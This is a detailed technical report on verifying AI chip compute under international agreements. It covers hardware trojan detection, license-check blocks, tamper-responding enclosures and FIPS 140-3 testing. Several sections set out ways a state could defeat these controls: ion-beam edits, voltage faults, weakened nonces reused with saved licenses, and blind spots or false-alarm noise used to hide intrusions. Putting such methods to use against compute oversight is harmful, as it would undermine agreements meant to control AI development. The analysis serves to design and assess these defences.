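The false alarm rate is manageable, at about one in 3,300 cells on the 90 nm chip, the worst case. But inspectors would have to resolve each false alarm before accusing a state of cheating. Dirt caused many of them, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. A clean room and better microscopes should reduce this problem.

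Time is a greater difficulty for AI chips. The team examined just under 1 square millimetre of the 28 nm chip, while an H100 is about 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph one layer of an H100, and longer if its smaller features required sharper images. A verification block of 1 square millimetre would take less than two days, but someone could put the trojan outside the block, for example in the wires that bring it the operation count. The study also examined only the layer with the cells, so it doesn't show how well inspectors would find a change confined to the wiring above.

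### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to see whether better microscopes would have caught the missed changes. They compared the positions of vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots on each cell. Averaging up to 50 images of each type of cell removed most of the noise from dust and poor focus, so any remaining similarity came from the cells themselves.

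They found pairs of cells with different functions but the same pattern of vias. The 28 nm process had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm processes had one each, and the 65 nm process had none, though its closest pair was 97% similar. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs, so an attacker could reverse a signal by swapping one for the other, without moving a wire.

To show what such a swap could do, the researchers designed a trojan for Ibex, another open-source processor. Two swaps in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. The researchers simulated the altered designs but didn't manufacture them. This trojan is always active, so a test that tried a forbidden action would expose it. Adding a trigger would take many more swaps.

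Their improved software found all six replaced cells on each of Puschner and colleagues' chips, including the three that the original software had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright spots in the images for vias. Detection also depended on which cells had been swapped, and the software missed most swaps when the researchers tested the most similar pairs at 28 nm.

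An honest designer can fix this with little overhead. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned their 28 nm processor without the nine types of cell that made up the five identical pairs. This enlarged the chip by 0.013% and changed its speed and power by less than 0.05%. An attacker at the foundry could still insert the omitted cells, but they would no longer look like anything in the design. An agreement could require verification blocks to omit these cells, and inspectors could check compliance from the design files alone.

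The researchers expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink. This is a reasonable guess but not yet a measured trend, because their evidence comes from a single 28 nm process, several generations older than the 5 nm-class process used for the H100.

The public evidence at 7 nm covers how easily an attacker could add a trojan to a layout, not how well inspectors could find one in a finished chip. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to leave no room for trojans in their layouts, while three experts tried to insert them. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. Designers can make it harder for a foundry to insert a trojan, but a Verifier would still have to inspect the chips.

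### What a full check would involve

Baker and colleagues describe how a Verifier could check a chip from suppliers it doesn't trust. The manufactured chip has to match the layout, the layout has to match the circuit design, and the circuit design has to be free of backdoors and serious mistakes.

Inspectors would check that chips match their layout by stripping and imaging a random sample, which destroys the sampled chips. At about $30,000 each, a sample of 300 H100s would cost $9 million, a small sum compared with the value of a large fleet. Baker and colleagues suggest overseeing the manufacturing process instead of, or in addition to, inspecting samples.

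Inspectors can check the layout against the design by using software to work backwards from the shapes to the circuit, as companies already do in patent disputes. They could instead rerun the design software and see whether it produces the same layout. But the software doesn't always give the same result twice, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that design work on one modern chip uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores in parallel. Inspectors would also need design software that both sides trust.

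Checking the design is probably the hardest part. Reviewers can run test cases and hire experts to attack the design. For a small circuit, they may also be able to use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the circuit meets its specification. Formal verification takes a lot of skilled labour and is difficult to apply to complex hardware, although Baker and colleagues expect progress in AI to reduce the cost. The proof also covers only the requirements in the specification. If the specification doesn't require the counter to keep running in a test mode, a circuit that stops counting in that mode can pass.

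The reviewers have to check how the root of trust connects to the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that even an open and flawless root of trust could be a decoy that the rest of the chip ignores. The first code that runs at power-up also needs physical inspection, because malicious firmware can report a false fingerprint of itself. Manufacturers often write this code permanently into the chip, so a software update can't repair it.

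Stripping and imaging a chip with up to 100 layers could take too long to catch cheating in time. Baker and colleagues propose doing the work in parallel. Inspectors could use a separate copy of the chip for each layer, examine several samples of each layer at once, and use microscopes with many electron beams. Some mask-writing machines already have 260,000 beams. Inspectors could also image only the parts that matter most.

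Imaging each layer on a different chip works well if the trojan is in the masks, because every chip then has it, but works badly if only some chips are altered. Suppose 1% of the chips have a change visible on only one of their 100 layers. An inspector who images one random layer of each sampled chip has a 1% chance of choosing the right layer on an altered chip, so *q* in the sampling formula is 0.01. A 90% chance of detection would then require sampling about 23,000 chips instead of 230. To find a trojan that a foundry had put into selected wafers, inspectors would need to image every relevant layer of each chip they sample.

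### When the designer is also a suspect

Most research on trojans assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory. Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. both start from a clean design file. In an agreement between rival powers, the chip's designer may be a company in the inspected state or the inspecting state. Several computer-security experts interviewed by Baker et al. said this situation differed from the threats they normally consider.

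Comparing images of the chip with its layout can't expose a trojan that the designer put into the original file, so the Verifier has to rely on reviewing the design.

A dishonest designer can also cheat without a trojan, for example by understating the chip's speed. A Verifier who estimates computing from the number of chips and their hours of use would then underestimate the total. If chips were twice as fast as their published specification, 10,000 of them could reach 10²⁶ operations in about five months, while the Verifier would expect it to take ten. Baker and colleagues suggest testing new chips against familiar ones, or using images to work out how many operations a chip can do per clock cycle and measuring the clock speed from outside.

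Designers normally also hold the keys that approve firmware updates. A company under its government's control could sign a version that falsifies reports, and every chip would accept it as genuine. The parties would need a way to revoke such keys and their own record of the approved firmware's fingerprint. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover and Verifier could produce this fingerprint together by simulating a correct start-up.

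All of this requires chip companies to show their designs to people they would normally keep out. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip designs, which may reduce the harm from disclosure, but this is unlikely to reassure companies much. Limiting disclosure to the verification block and its connections would protect most of their secrets, but the other state would be unable to check the rest of the chip.

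### The buyer's fear of a backdoor

A state that buys its chips may worry that the seller has added something to them for the seller's government. China raised this concern about Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules.

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It didn't publish technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have them, because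 hackers could exploit them.

Nvidia had a strong commercial reason not to install a secret backdoor, since it could have lost one of its largest markets if the backdoor were discovered. But China couldn't confirm Nvidia's denial from the chips alone. Chinese laboratories could open H20s and compare them, which might reveal a few altered chips in a clean batch but wouldn't reveal a trojan present in every H20. To find one, they would need Nvidia's layout and circuit design, or would have to reconstruct the circuit and work out what each part was for.

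The dispute also bears on verification blocks that nobody has tampered with. A license check lets an outside party stop a chip, which is close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared. Under an agreement, the buyer would have known about the feature and consented to it, but would still want proof that the check did only what the agreement allowed and that the seller's government couldn't use it alone.

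A state could build its own chips instead of using the seller's, but its rival would then distrust the block for the same reasons. Baker and colleagues think the problem is easier to solve for monitoring devices that sit outside the AI chip. The Verifier could buy these devices from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the results. The comparison would reveal a trojan in one supplier's device unless the others had been altered to give the same false answer. The Prover would also need to inspect the devices, because they would be installed in its data centres.

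## Distributed checks and sealed enclosures as defences

Designers have proposed two main ways to protect a verification block from the chip's owner. Petrie's embedded blocks spread the license check across the chip, while FlexHEG puts a separate monitor, the guarantee processor, inside a sealed enclosure. Both approaches are meant to raise the attacker's cost per chip, but a weakness shared by all the chips could lower it.

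### How the embedded blocks work

In Petrie's design, each block controls a small, essential piece of the chip's ordinary circuitry, such as a switch that routes data left or right according to its address. The circuitry works only while the block has some usage allowance left:

1. When the chip powers up, the allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The owner sends the nonce to the authority that issues licenses.
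3. The authority signs a license for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against the public key wired into its circuit, and checks that the license matches the nonce.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuitry halts until the block receives another valid license.

Because the chip stops by default, the authority can shut down a smuggled one by withholding its next license, without having to find it or send it an "off" signal.

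The nonce prevents the owner from reusing old licenses. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block renewed its license twice a day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.7 × 10¹³ licenses. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches one from any earlier license is roughly 10⁻²⁵.

The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows up to 40,000 for the whole block. On a chip the size of an H100, with 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would use

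10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the transistors. That is about 4 square millimetres of an 814-square-millimetre chip, if the blocks are as dense as the rest.

Running the system is more demanding. For a million chips, the authority would have to sign about 230,000 licenses a second. Each chip would also send 160 kilobytes of nonces at every renewal. Petrie's figure is about 10 kilobytes, which corresponds to a chip with several hundred blocks. He acknowledges that even that much could worry the owner of an isolated data centre, because numbers that look random could conceal stolen data.

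### Thousands of edits per chip

If an attacker had to alter 5,000 of the 10,000 blocks with a focused ion beam (FIB), and each edit took ten minutes, one chip would need 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours, of tool time. Altering 10,000 chips would take 8.3 million hours, which is about 950 tools running continuously for a year. The number of edits and the time per edit are both assumptions, and each edit would probably take longer than ten minutes.

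At university rental rates, the tool time alone would cost between $83,000 and $292,000 per chip. An operation with $1 billion for 10,000 chips would have $100,000 per chip, enough for only the bottom of that range.

Accidents might be a bigger obstacle than tool time. If each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip usable, the chance that a chip survives all 5,000 edits is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The state would ruin nearly 150 chips for each one it unlocked. At 99.99% per edit, about 61% of chips would survive. Petrie suggests making accidents more likely by placing the security transistors right next to the circuitry they control, and giving each block duplicate counters so that one cut isn't enough. But a bad edit might disable only the part of the chip around it. Manufacturers already sell chips with faulty sections switched off, and an attacker might be able to do the same.

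### Attacks that reach every block at once

This arithmetic holds only if the attacker has to defeat the blocks one at a time. But identical blocks share a design, a power supply and a manufacturer, so a method that defeats one may defeat them all. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of finding a way past one block, and a one-in-five chance that the same method works on every other block. The state then has a 2% chance of unlocking the whole chip with little extra effort, whether the chip has ten blocks or 10,000.

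A shared design could contain a mistake in the signature check or leave a path through the chip unguarded. If a path is unguarded, an owner could rewrite its programs to use only that path. Petrie recommends auditing the chip's layout to confirm that every path for computing or moving data passes through several blocks.

Because the blocks share a power supply, one voltage drop could reach many of them. An attacker would have to fault thousands of blocks, but not all at once, because a block that accepts a forged license keeps its allowance. If each voltage drop reached every block, and each block failed independently and as often as the AMD processors that Buhren and Krachenfels attacked, about 76% of the blocks would accept a forged license within an hour and 99.7% within four. Unlocking all 10,000 would take about seven hours, compared with an average of 42 minutes for a single block.

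Petrie's other countermeasures would help more. If each block waits a random time before its check, the attack slows down, and early allowances may run out before the attacker has unlocked the remaining blocks. If each block's detector noticed one disturbance in ten and reset the allowance, only about 1% of the blocks would be unlocked at any moment. The design's resistance to voltage attacks therefore depends more on the detectors than on the number of blocks. But the detectors would probably share a design too, so they might all miss the same disturbance.

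A dishonest manufacturer could weaken every block's random number generator. A trojan like the one Becker and colleagues designed could leave only 32 unpredictable bits in each nonce, or 4.3 billion possible values. A fleet of 10,000 chips, each with 10,000 blocks renewing twice a day, would use 200 million nonces a day. After about three weeks, the owner would have saved licenses for more than 60% of the possible nonces. The owner could then restart a block until one of those nonces came up and reuse the saved license, so it would never need a new one.

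Petrie proposes addressing these shared weaknesses by putting several kinds of block on the same chip. Some could use different signature algorithms, including ones designed to resist quantum computers. Others could do without a random number generator by combining the block's own number with a count of past licenses. The count would use up one antifuse per license, or about 2,000 for five years of daily licenses. But writing to an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off.

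Another kind would use no cryptography. The block and the authority would share 10,000 secret bits. Each nonce would select 50 of them, and a valid license would have to contain their values. After about 100 monthly licenses, the owner could have seen up to half the secret. Petrie estimates that guessing the missing bits would then take 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one a second.

This estimate looks too high if the block issues a new nonce after each wrong guess. For each of the 50 bits, the owner has a one-in-two chance of already knowing the value, and otherwise a one-in-two chance of guessing it. The chance of passing is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million, so passing would take about 20 days at one attempt a second. Since each license lasts a month, the owner could keep the block running indefinitely. A longer secret would fix the problem.

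Mixing designs also works only if the different kinds guard the same circuits. Suppose a chip has four kinds of block, each guarding a separate quarter of the chip. An owner who defeated one kind could use a quarter of every chip, so 40,000 chips would provide the computing power of 10,000. If all four kinds guarded every path, the owner would have to defeat all four, although one factory would still have made them all.

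### Whether the blocks are too small to protect themselves

Ansari argues that Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors "appears tight" once designers add protection against faults and side channels. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that such protection uses space and power. The signature circuit uses about 36,000 transistors, leaving about 4,000 for everything else.

The objection is stronger for blocks that store secret keys, which need both side-channel protection and fault detectors. Public-key blocks hold no secret, so they need only the fault detectors. But the chip has enough transistors for full protection. If it made each block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the transistors, or designers could stay at 0.5% by using 1,000 blocks. Ansari's point therefore makes the design more expensive or reduces the number of blocks, but doesn't rule it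 out.

Ansari also points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single protected boundary. An enclosure can concentrate all its protection in one place but creates a single point of failure. Ansari favours enclosed designs for international verification.

### What the enclosure protects and how it senses intrusion

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. A sealed enclosure holds the processor, one or more AI chips and all their memory, so an attacker would have to get inside it before inserting an interposer of the kind used in the 2025 memory attacks. The guarantee processor can be small and open-source, which lets outsiders audit it without seeing the AI chip's design.

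Data must be encrypted before it leaves the enclosure, or the owner could read or alter it on the way to other chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025, *Part II*) estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption. A larger enclosure would contain more of these links, so less traffic would need to be encrypted.

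Sealed enclosures usually detect intrusion with a mesh, which is a long, thin conductor that zigzags through the enclosure wall. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts the conductor or connects two parts of it. Other sensors can detect laser light, radiation, unusual voltages and rapid temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working when the main power is off, and the system treats losing both power sources as an attack.

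*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) describes another method, a system that sends radio signals around the inside of a closed metal case and monitors how they arrive. Inserting an object changes the received signal. The paper reports tests on 19-inch servers, which are much more like AI hardware than a payment terminal is. But Petrie and Aarne note that the detection tests used only metal probes, so they don't show how well the system would detect plastic or glass tools.

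An enclosure can also produce the secret key. No two meshes are exactly alike, so their electrical properties can serve as a fingerprint, known as a physically unclonable function (PUF). The device measures the mesh at power-up, corrects for small variations and calculates the key from the result. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the key. Immler and colleagues built such an envelope in 2018, using a foil with printed electrodes whose capacitances provide the key. It needs no battery, because there is no stored key to erase when the power is off.

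Petrie and Aarne identify several limits to this method. Calculating the key can take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a thousandth of a second, so a running device would need those sensors as well. After each measurement, the key also passes through ordinary wires and memory cells, where an attacker with a laser or a needle might read it. Designers would have to arrange the enclosure so that nobody could reach those parts without first destroying the fingerprint.

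Strong enclosures are already sold commercially. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. IBM's are coprocessors that store keys and perform cryptographic calculations for customers such as banks. According to HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, the other company's product is a whole server, so a sealed enclosure can already hold a full computer.

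Petrie and Aarne know of no public attack that has broken these devices, although someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. The makers publish little about their protections, so outsiders can't easily judge how much effort an attack would take. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an earlier FlexHEG study, described it as unclear whether states could get into the best enclosures. By 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, but couldn't estimate the cost per device.

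Whether enclosures would stop large-scale cheating depends on the effort and risk of detection involved in opening each one. If opening one takes a skilled team a week and often triggers the alarm, a Prover would struggle to open 10,000. But if the team finds a blind spot that is in the same place on every unit, a technician with a drilling template might open several a day. Enclosures with a fixed, uniform design are therefore also vulnerable to a class break.

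The guarantee processor raises the same doubts about its manufacturer as the embedded blocks do. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three processors from different makers and acting on the answer that at least two give. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no processor trusted by both sides. The Prover and Verifier each use their own devices, and passive optical splitters let the Prover check everything sent to the Verifier. The system monitors the data centre's connections to the outside world, so it makes the results of hidden computing hard to get out of the building but doesn't directly prevent the computing. It also relies on guards or cameras to make sure there are no other connections.

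### Erasing the keys or destroying the chip

When the enclosure detects an intrusion, it can erase the key that signs the chip's reports, so that the chip can no longer produce reports the Verifier will accept. This defence is enough if the Prover wants to stay in the agreement, because the Prover has to explain why a chip has stopped reporting. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip send a regular "all OK" signal, so that the Verifier can investigate any chip that stops sending it.

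Erasing the key does little against a state that is openly leaving the agreement, because the state doesn't need signed reports and the AI chip can still do arithmetic. To prevent further use, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the state can disconnect the alarm. Encrypting the chip's firmware with a key from the enclosure would make the chip useless once that key was erased. This would work only until someone leaked an unencrypted copy of the firmware, and one leak from the manufacturer could unlock every chip.

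To make the damage harder to reverse, Petrie and colleagues propose scattering thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip and designing nearby circuits to stop working once these have fired. Capacitors would provide the energy to fire them, even with the power off. They raise the possibility that an automated focused ion beam (FIB) tool could repair the damage, but at ten minutes per antifuse, repairing a million would take one tool 19 years per chip. An attacker would do better to cut the alarm wire before the antifuses fire. Several independent sensors, each with its own trigger, would make that harder.

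Adding antifuses requires changing the AI chip's design. Designers could instead place large capacitors next to an existing chip to send a destructive surge through it, or pack the chip with nanothermite, a material that burns intensely when ignited. Nanothermite would leave no doubt that the chip was destroyed, but it could complicate manufacturing and create a safety hazard.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor, to reassure a Prover that nobody, including its rival, could trigger these devices remotely. The Prover's inspectors would still want to confirm that no hidden connection existed.

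### Cooling and repairing a sealed chip

IBM's coprocessors produce far less heat than AI chips. An H100 gives off about 700 watts and Nvidia's B200 up to 1,200, and all of it has to get through the enclosure. If a layer of the wall has thickness *L*, area *A* and thermal conductivity *k*, then carrying *q* watts through it requires a temperature difference of

Δ*T* = *qL* ÷ (*kA*)

Petrie and colleagues calculate the temperature difference across a copper wall 2 centimetres thick between an H100-sized chip and its cooler. Copper conducts heat very well (*k* ≈ 401), and the difference is about 42 °C. With the outside of the wall at 20 °C, the chip would be at 62 °C, which is acceptable.

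But solid copper can't sense an intrusion, and a mesh needs electrical insulation around its conductors. Ordinary plastic film has a thermal conductivity of about 0.2 W/m·K. A layer a tenth of a millimetre thick, covering the same area, would need a temperature difference of more than 400 °C to carry the chip's heat, which would destroy the chip. A mesh on plastic film therefore can't go between the chip and its cooler. Designers would have to use an electrical insulator that conducts heat much better, or put the cooler inside the enclosure.

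If the cooler is inside the enclosure, the heat still has to get out. Petrie and Aarne describe pipes that bring liquid through the wall, with a protective layer at the openings. Alternatively, a closed loop of liquid could stay inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so there would be no open channel into the enclosure. For air-cooled chips, they suggest a metal foam that lets air through but blocks straight tools, with a radio system to detect changes in the foam's shape.

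The need for repairs affects how many chips to put in each enclosure. The table is based on the assumptions that 5% of chips fail each year and that a Prover wants 10,000 chips.

| Chips per enclosure | Enclosures the Prover must open | Chance that at least one chip in an enclosure fails within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 8 | 1,250 | 34% |
| 72 (one Nvidia NVL72 rack) | 139 | 98% |

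With one chip per enclosure, technicians can replace a failed unit without opening it, and an attacker has to break into every unit separately. But each enclosure has to fit one model of chip closely, and its cooling has to work in a small space. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but at this failure rate almost every rack would need a repair within a year. Each repair would give the Prover a legitimate reason to open the enclosure and a chance to tamper with the chips.

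Petrie and Aarne suggest adding spare chips so that a sealed rack can tolerate some failures. If 5% of chips fail each year, a rack would have to start with about 93 chips, 29% more than it needs, to have 72 working after five years. They expect spares to work better in racks like the NVL72, where chips communicate through central switches, than in grids like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

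### Twenty-seven false alarms a day

Vibration, ageing, a failing battery or a cooling fault could set off a tamper sensor even if nobody has touched the enclosure. If each chip has one false alarm in ten years on average, a fleet of 100,000 chips will have 10,000 a year. A training run that used the whole fleet would lose a chip roughly every 53 minutes.

If every alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $300 million a year. Over five years, replacing the chips would add about 50% to the cost of the fleet. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept an extra cost of 1–2% normally, about 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level support. To keep losses to 1% of the fleet over five years, each chip could average no more than one false alarm every 500 years.

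Proving that an enclosure is that reliable would take a large trial. If 1,500 units ran for a year without a false alarm, the maker could be about 95% confident that the rate was below one per unit every 500 years. The trial would also have to reproduce the heat and vibration of a working data centre. Making the sensors less sensitive would easily reduce false alarms, but it would also make tampering harder to detect. *Anti-Tamper Radio* describes the same conflict between security and reliability in existing enclosures.

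Erasing a chip's keys is easier to reverse than destroying the chip, because a trusted facility could inspect the chip and give it a new key. But with 10,000 false alarms expected in a year, the Verifier would have to examine about 27 chips a day, and the false alarms could hide real attacks. The yearly total would vary by about 100 through chance alone, so a Prover who broke into 100 enclosures could claim that those alarms were false and the total wouldn't look unusual, although breaking into several thousand would stand out.

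### Prototypes and timetables

In 2024, the FlexHEG researchers were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay from early 2026, reports a successful demonstration in November 2024 and about $4 million in funding from two philanthropic organisations. But it says no FlexHEG projects were active by the time of writing, and attributes this to weak commercial incentives and the cost of the work.

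Two start-ups have continued with parts of the idea. Earendil is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. TamperSec is developing enclosures that customers can add to existing servers, and Cankaya and colleagues cite its work as one possible approach to verification. Jonathan_H posted a hiring notice for a TamperSec engineer to design and prototype the tamper-detection parts, which suggests the product was still in development. Jonathan_H also supplied the low estimate for the cost of a FIB edit, and a company that sells protection against such edits benefits if customers think the edits are cheap.

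In April 2026, Ansari still rated both embedded blocks and FlexHEGs as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Given the 2024 demonstration, this rating is slightly too harsh for the guarantee processor, but it seems fair for the enclosure, which is the part that has to withstand tampering by a state.

Published estimates of how long the work would take differ mainly because they cover different things. Ansari cites CNAS's estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier development.

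| Source | What would be ready | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | On-chip mechanisms, widely deployed | 5.5 to 8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG chips that have displaced older chips in frontier AI | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Tamper-evident enclosures ready to add to existing hardware | 1 to 3 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Tamper-evident additions, widely deployed | 3 to 8 years |
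| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Fully tamper-proof chips, widely deployed | 6 to 12 years |

The rough agreement between these ranges is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the FlexHEG reports, and the 2026 essay starts from CNAS's figures and subtracts about a year for progress since then. Petrie and Aarne's shorter range also covers only the time to redesign and replace chips, so it would be too short if nobody had yet invented an enclosure that could withstand a state.

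Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs to be ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for 2025 to 2030. It no longer looks possible to have chips with the hardware built in by then. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chip companies started work in January 2027, the new chips would displace older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. An agreement signed before then would have to rely mostly on enclosures and seals added to chips that states already own.

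## What the FIPS 140-3 levels require and test

The strongest sealed enclosures on the market have the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Negotiators who needed a ready-made requirement for verification blocks might choose the same rating. The rating means that a laboratory has checked a device against a published list of requirements, mostly using workshop tools. These checks don't measure how much a state would have to spend to break into the device.

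### What the standard certifies, and for whom

FIPS 140-3, the current version, applies to cryptographic modules. A module is any combination of hardware, software and firmware that does cryptography inside a boundary its maker defines. It can be a single chip, a circuit board, a network router or a library of code.

The United States and Canada have run the validation program together since 1995. Before then, each government office had to judge encryption products for itself, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information, and they treat unvalidated cryptography as no protection. Private companies can use the standard if they wish.

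NIST's standards don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve (Schaffer, 2020, *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)*). So the US doesn't, by default, rely on FIPS 140-3 to protect its military secrets from foreign states, which are the attackers a verification block would face.

FIPS 140-3 contains few technical requirements of its own and refers instead to two international standards. ISO/IEC 19790:2012 lists what a module must do, and ISO/IEC 24759:2017 describes how laboratories test it. For each requirement, the testing standard lists what must be true of the module, the evidence the maker must supply, and the steps the tester must take. NIST can adjust these rules through its SP 800-140 publications, and it explains difficult points in separate guidance. According to its *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, NIST began accepting modules for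 validation under this system in September 2020.

A rival state might find requirements from an international committee easier to accept than purely American ones. But NIST and its Canadian counterpart still decide which modules pass.

ISO/IEC 19790 covers 11 areas, such as physical security, self-tests and the handling of keys, and has four levels of requirements. A module receives a level in each area, and its overall level is the lowest of these. Someone who wants to know how well a module resists tampering therefore has to look up its physical security level, which may be higher than the advertised overall level.

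### Physical requirements from Level 1 to Level 4

Each level adds to the requirements of the one below.

| Level | Main physical requirements | What happens if someone breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | Nothing |
| 2 | An opaque case or coating, and seals or other features that show tampering | The damage is visible to anyone who looks |
| 3 | A strong case or hard coating, sensors on covers and doors, openings that block probes, numbered seals | Opening a cover erases the keys |
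| 4 | Sensors around the whole case, monitoring of temperature and voltage, protection against induced faults | Breaking through the case at any point erases the keys |

Level 2 is tamper-evident, while Levels 3 and 4 are also tamper-responding. AMD's *Physical Security* describes the main step from Level 3 to Level 4 as extending detection and response to the entire enclosure. That step matters a great deal against a Prover, because a Prover who owns a Level 3 module can leave the cover closed and cut through a wall, which has to be hard but doesn't have to contain sensors.

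Many resins soften when hot and turn brittle when cold, so Schaffer has testers check the hardness of the casing or coating at the lowest and highest temperatures the maker intends for operating, storing or shipping the module. A Prover could heat or cool the module well beyond that range in its own laboratory.

Heat, cold and unusual voltages can also make the electronics malfunction. At Level 3, the maker can choose either environmental failure protection or environmental failure testing. Protection uses circuits that continuously measure temperature and voltage, and that shut the module down or erase its keys if either leaves the normal range. For testing, a laboratory takes a sample beyond its normal range and confirms that it keeps working properly, shuts down or erases its keys. Level 4 modules must have the protection circuits. NIST added a section on environmental testing to its guidance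 on November 20, 2026, so some details of these tests may have changed.

A module that responds to cold only by shutting down still holds its keys. Its tamper sensors would have to keep working while everything else was off, or a Prover could freeze the module and then open it.

Level 4 is also the only level that requires protection against induced faults. The module-testing company atsec (2024) lists this requirement among the changes from FIPS 140-2. Level 3's voltage monitoring might catch some of these attacks, but circuits designed to detect a failing power supply could be too slow to react to a drop lasting a few microseconds.

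### Testing with chisels, heat guns and oscilloscopes

A maker hires an accredited laboratory to test its module, and the laboratory sends a report to the validation program for review. Schaffer requires testers to support every yes or no by citing the maker's documents, or by describing their method and tools and giving detailed results.

To check that a module can erase its keys, FIPS 140-3 testers identify the keys it holds, give the command to erase them, and then try to use each one. They also check that the erasure is fast enough to keep an attacker from getting the keys first. This shows that erasure works once triggered, but not whether an attacker could reach the keys without triggering it. Whether testing would reveal such an attack depends on how hard the testers try to break in.

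NIST's manual gives examples of tools for that work, including utility knives, a rotary tool with drilling and grinding bits, jeweller's screwdrivers, dentist's picks and mirrors, a razor saw, pliers, a hammer, chisels, files, a heat gun, spray coolant, a magnifying glass and a strong lamp. It also lists goggles and gloves for chemical tests. For measurement, it lists a multimeter, a variable power supply, an oscilloscope or logic analyser, and a temperature chamber.

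| Task | Examples on NIST's list | Equipment in published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Getting through the casing | Rotary tool, chisel, heat gun | Chemicals and polishing tools |
| Looking inside | Magnifying glass, lamp, dentist's mirror | Electron microscope, infrared camera |
| Reading signals | Oscilloscope or logic analyser | Microprobing needles, infrared laser |
| Changing a circuit | None | Focused ion beam (FIB) |
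| Disturbing the voltage | Variable power supply | Purpose-built circuit costing about $42 |

The FIPS 140-3 tests differ greatly from an attack on silicon. For example, testers can check whether a casing is opaque using a lamp that emits visible light (400 to 750 nanometres). The back of a bare chip would look opaque under this lamp, but an infrared laser can read transistors through the same silicon.

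The list gives only examples and includes no separate tools for Level 4. Laboratories choose their own tools, so a laboratory that tests Level 4 modules may well have better equipment than the list describes. The list comes from the May 2025 edition of the manual. NIST issued version 2.5 that October, and NIST's *Allowed Test Methods* cites that version as allowing some kinds of test to use an emulator or simulator instead of the physical device.

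Some Level 4 modules probably resist attacks well beyond those the testing laboratory tried. A mesh that detects drilling, for example, also hinders an attacker with an FIB or a laser, who has to get past it to reach the chip. But the certificate doesn't measure this extra resistance, so a Verifier can't learn from it whether a Level 4 module would take a state's laboratory a week or a year to open.

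The tests for seals also assume a limited attacker. Under section 7.3.A of NIST's guidance, testers check whether someone can remove a seal and put the same one back without leaving evidence. The section excludes attackers who hide the damage with new material, such as paint or glue. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, which logs changes to the guidance, shows no revision of that section up to November 20, 2026.

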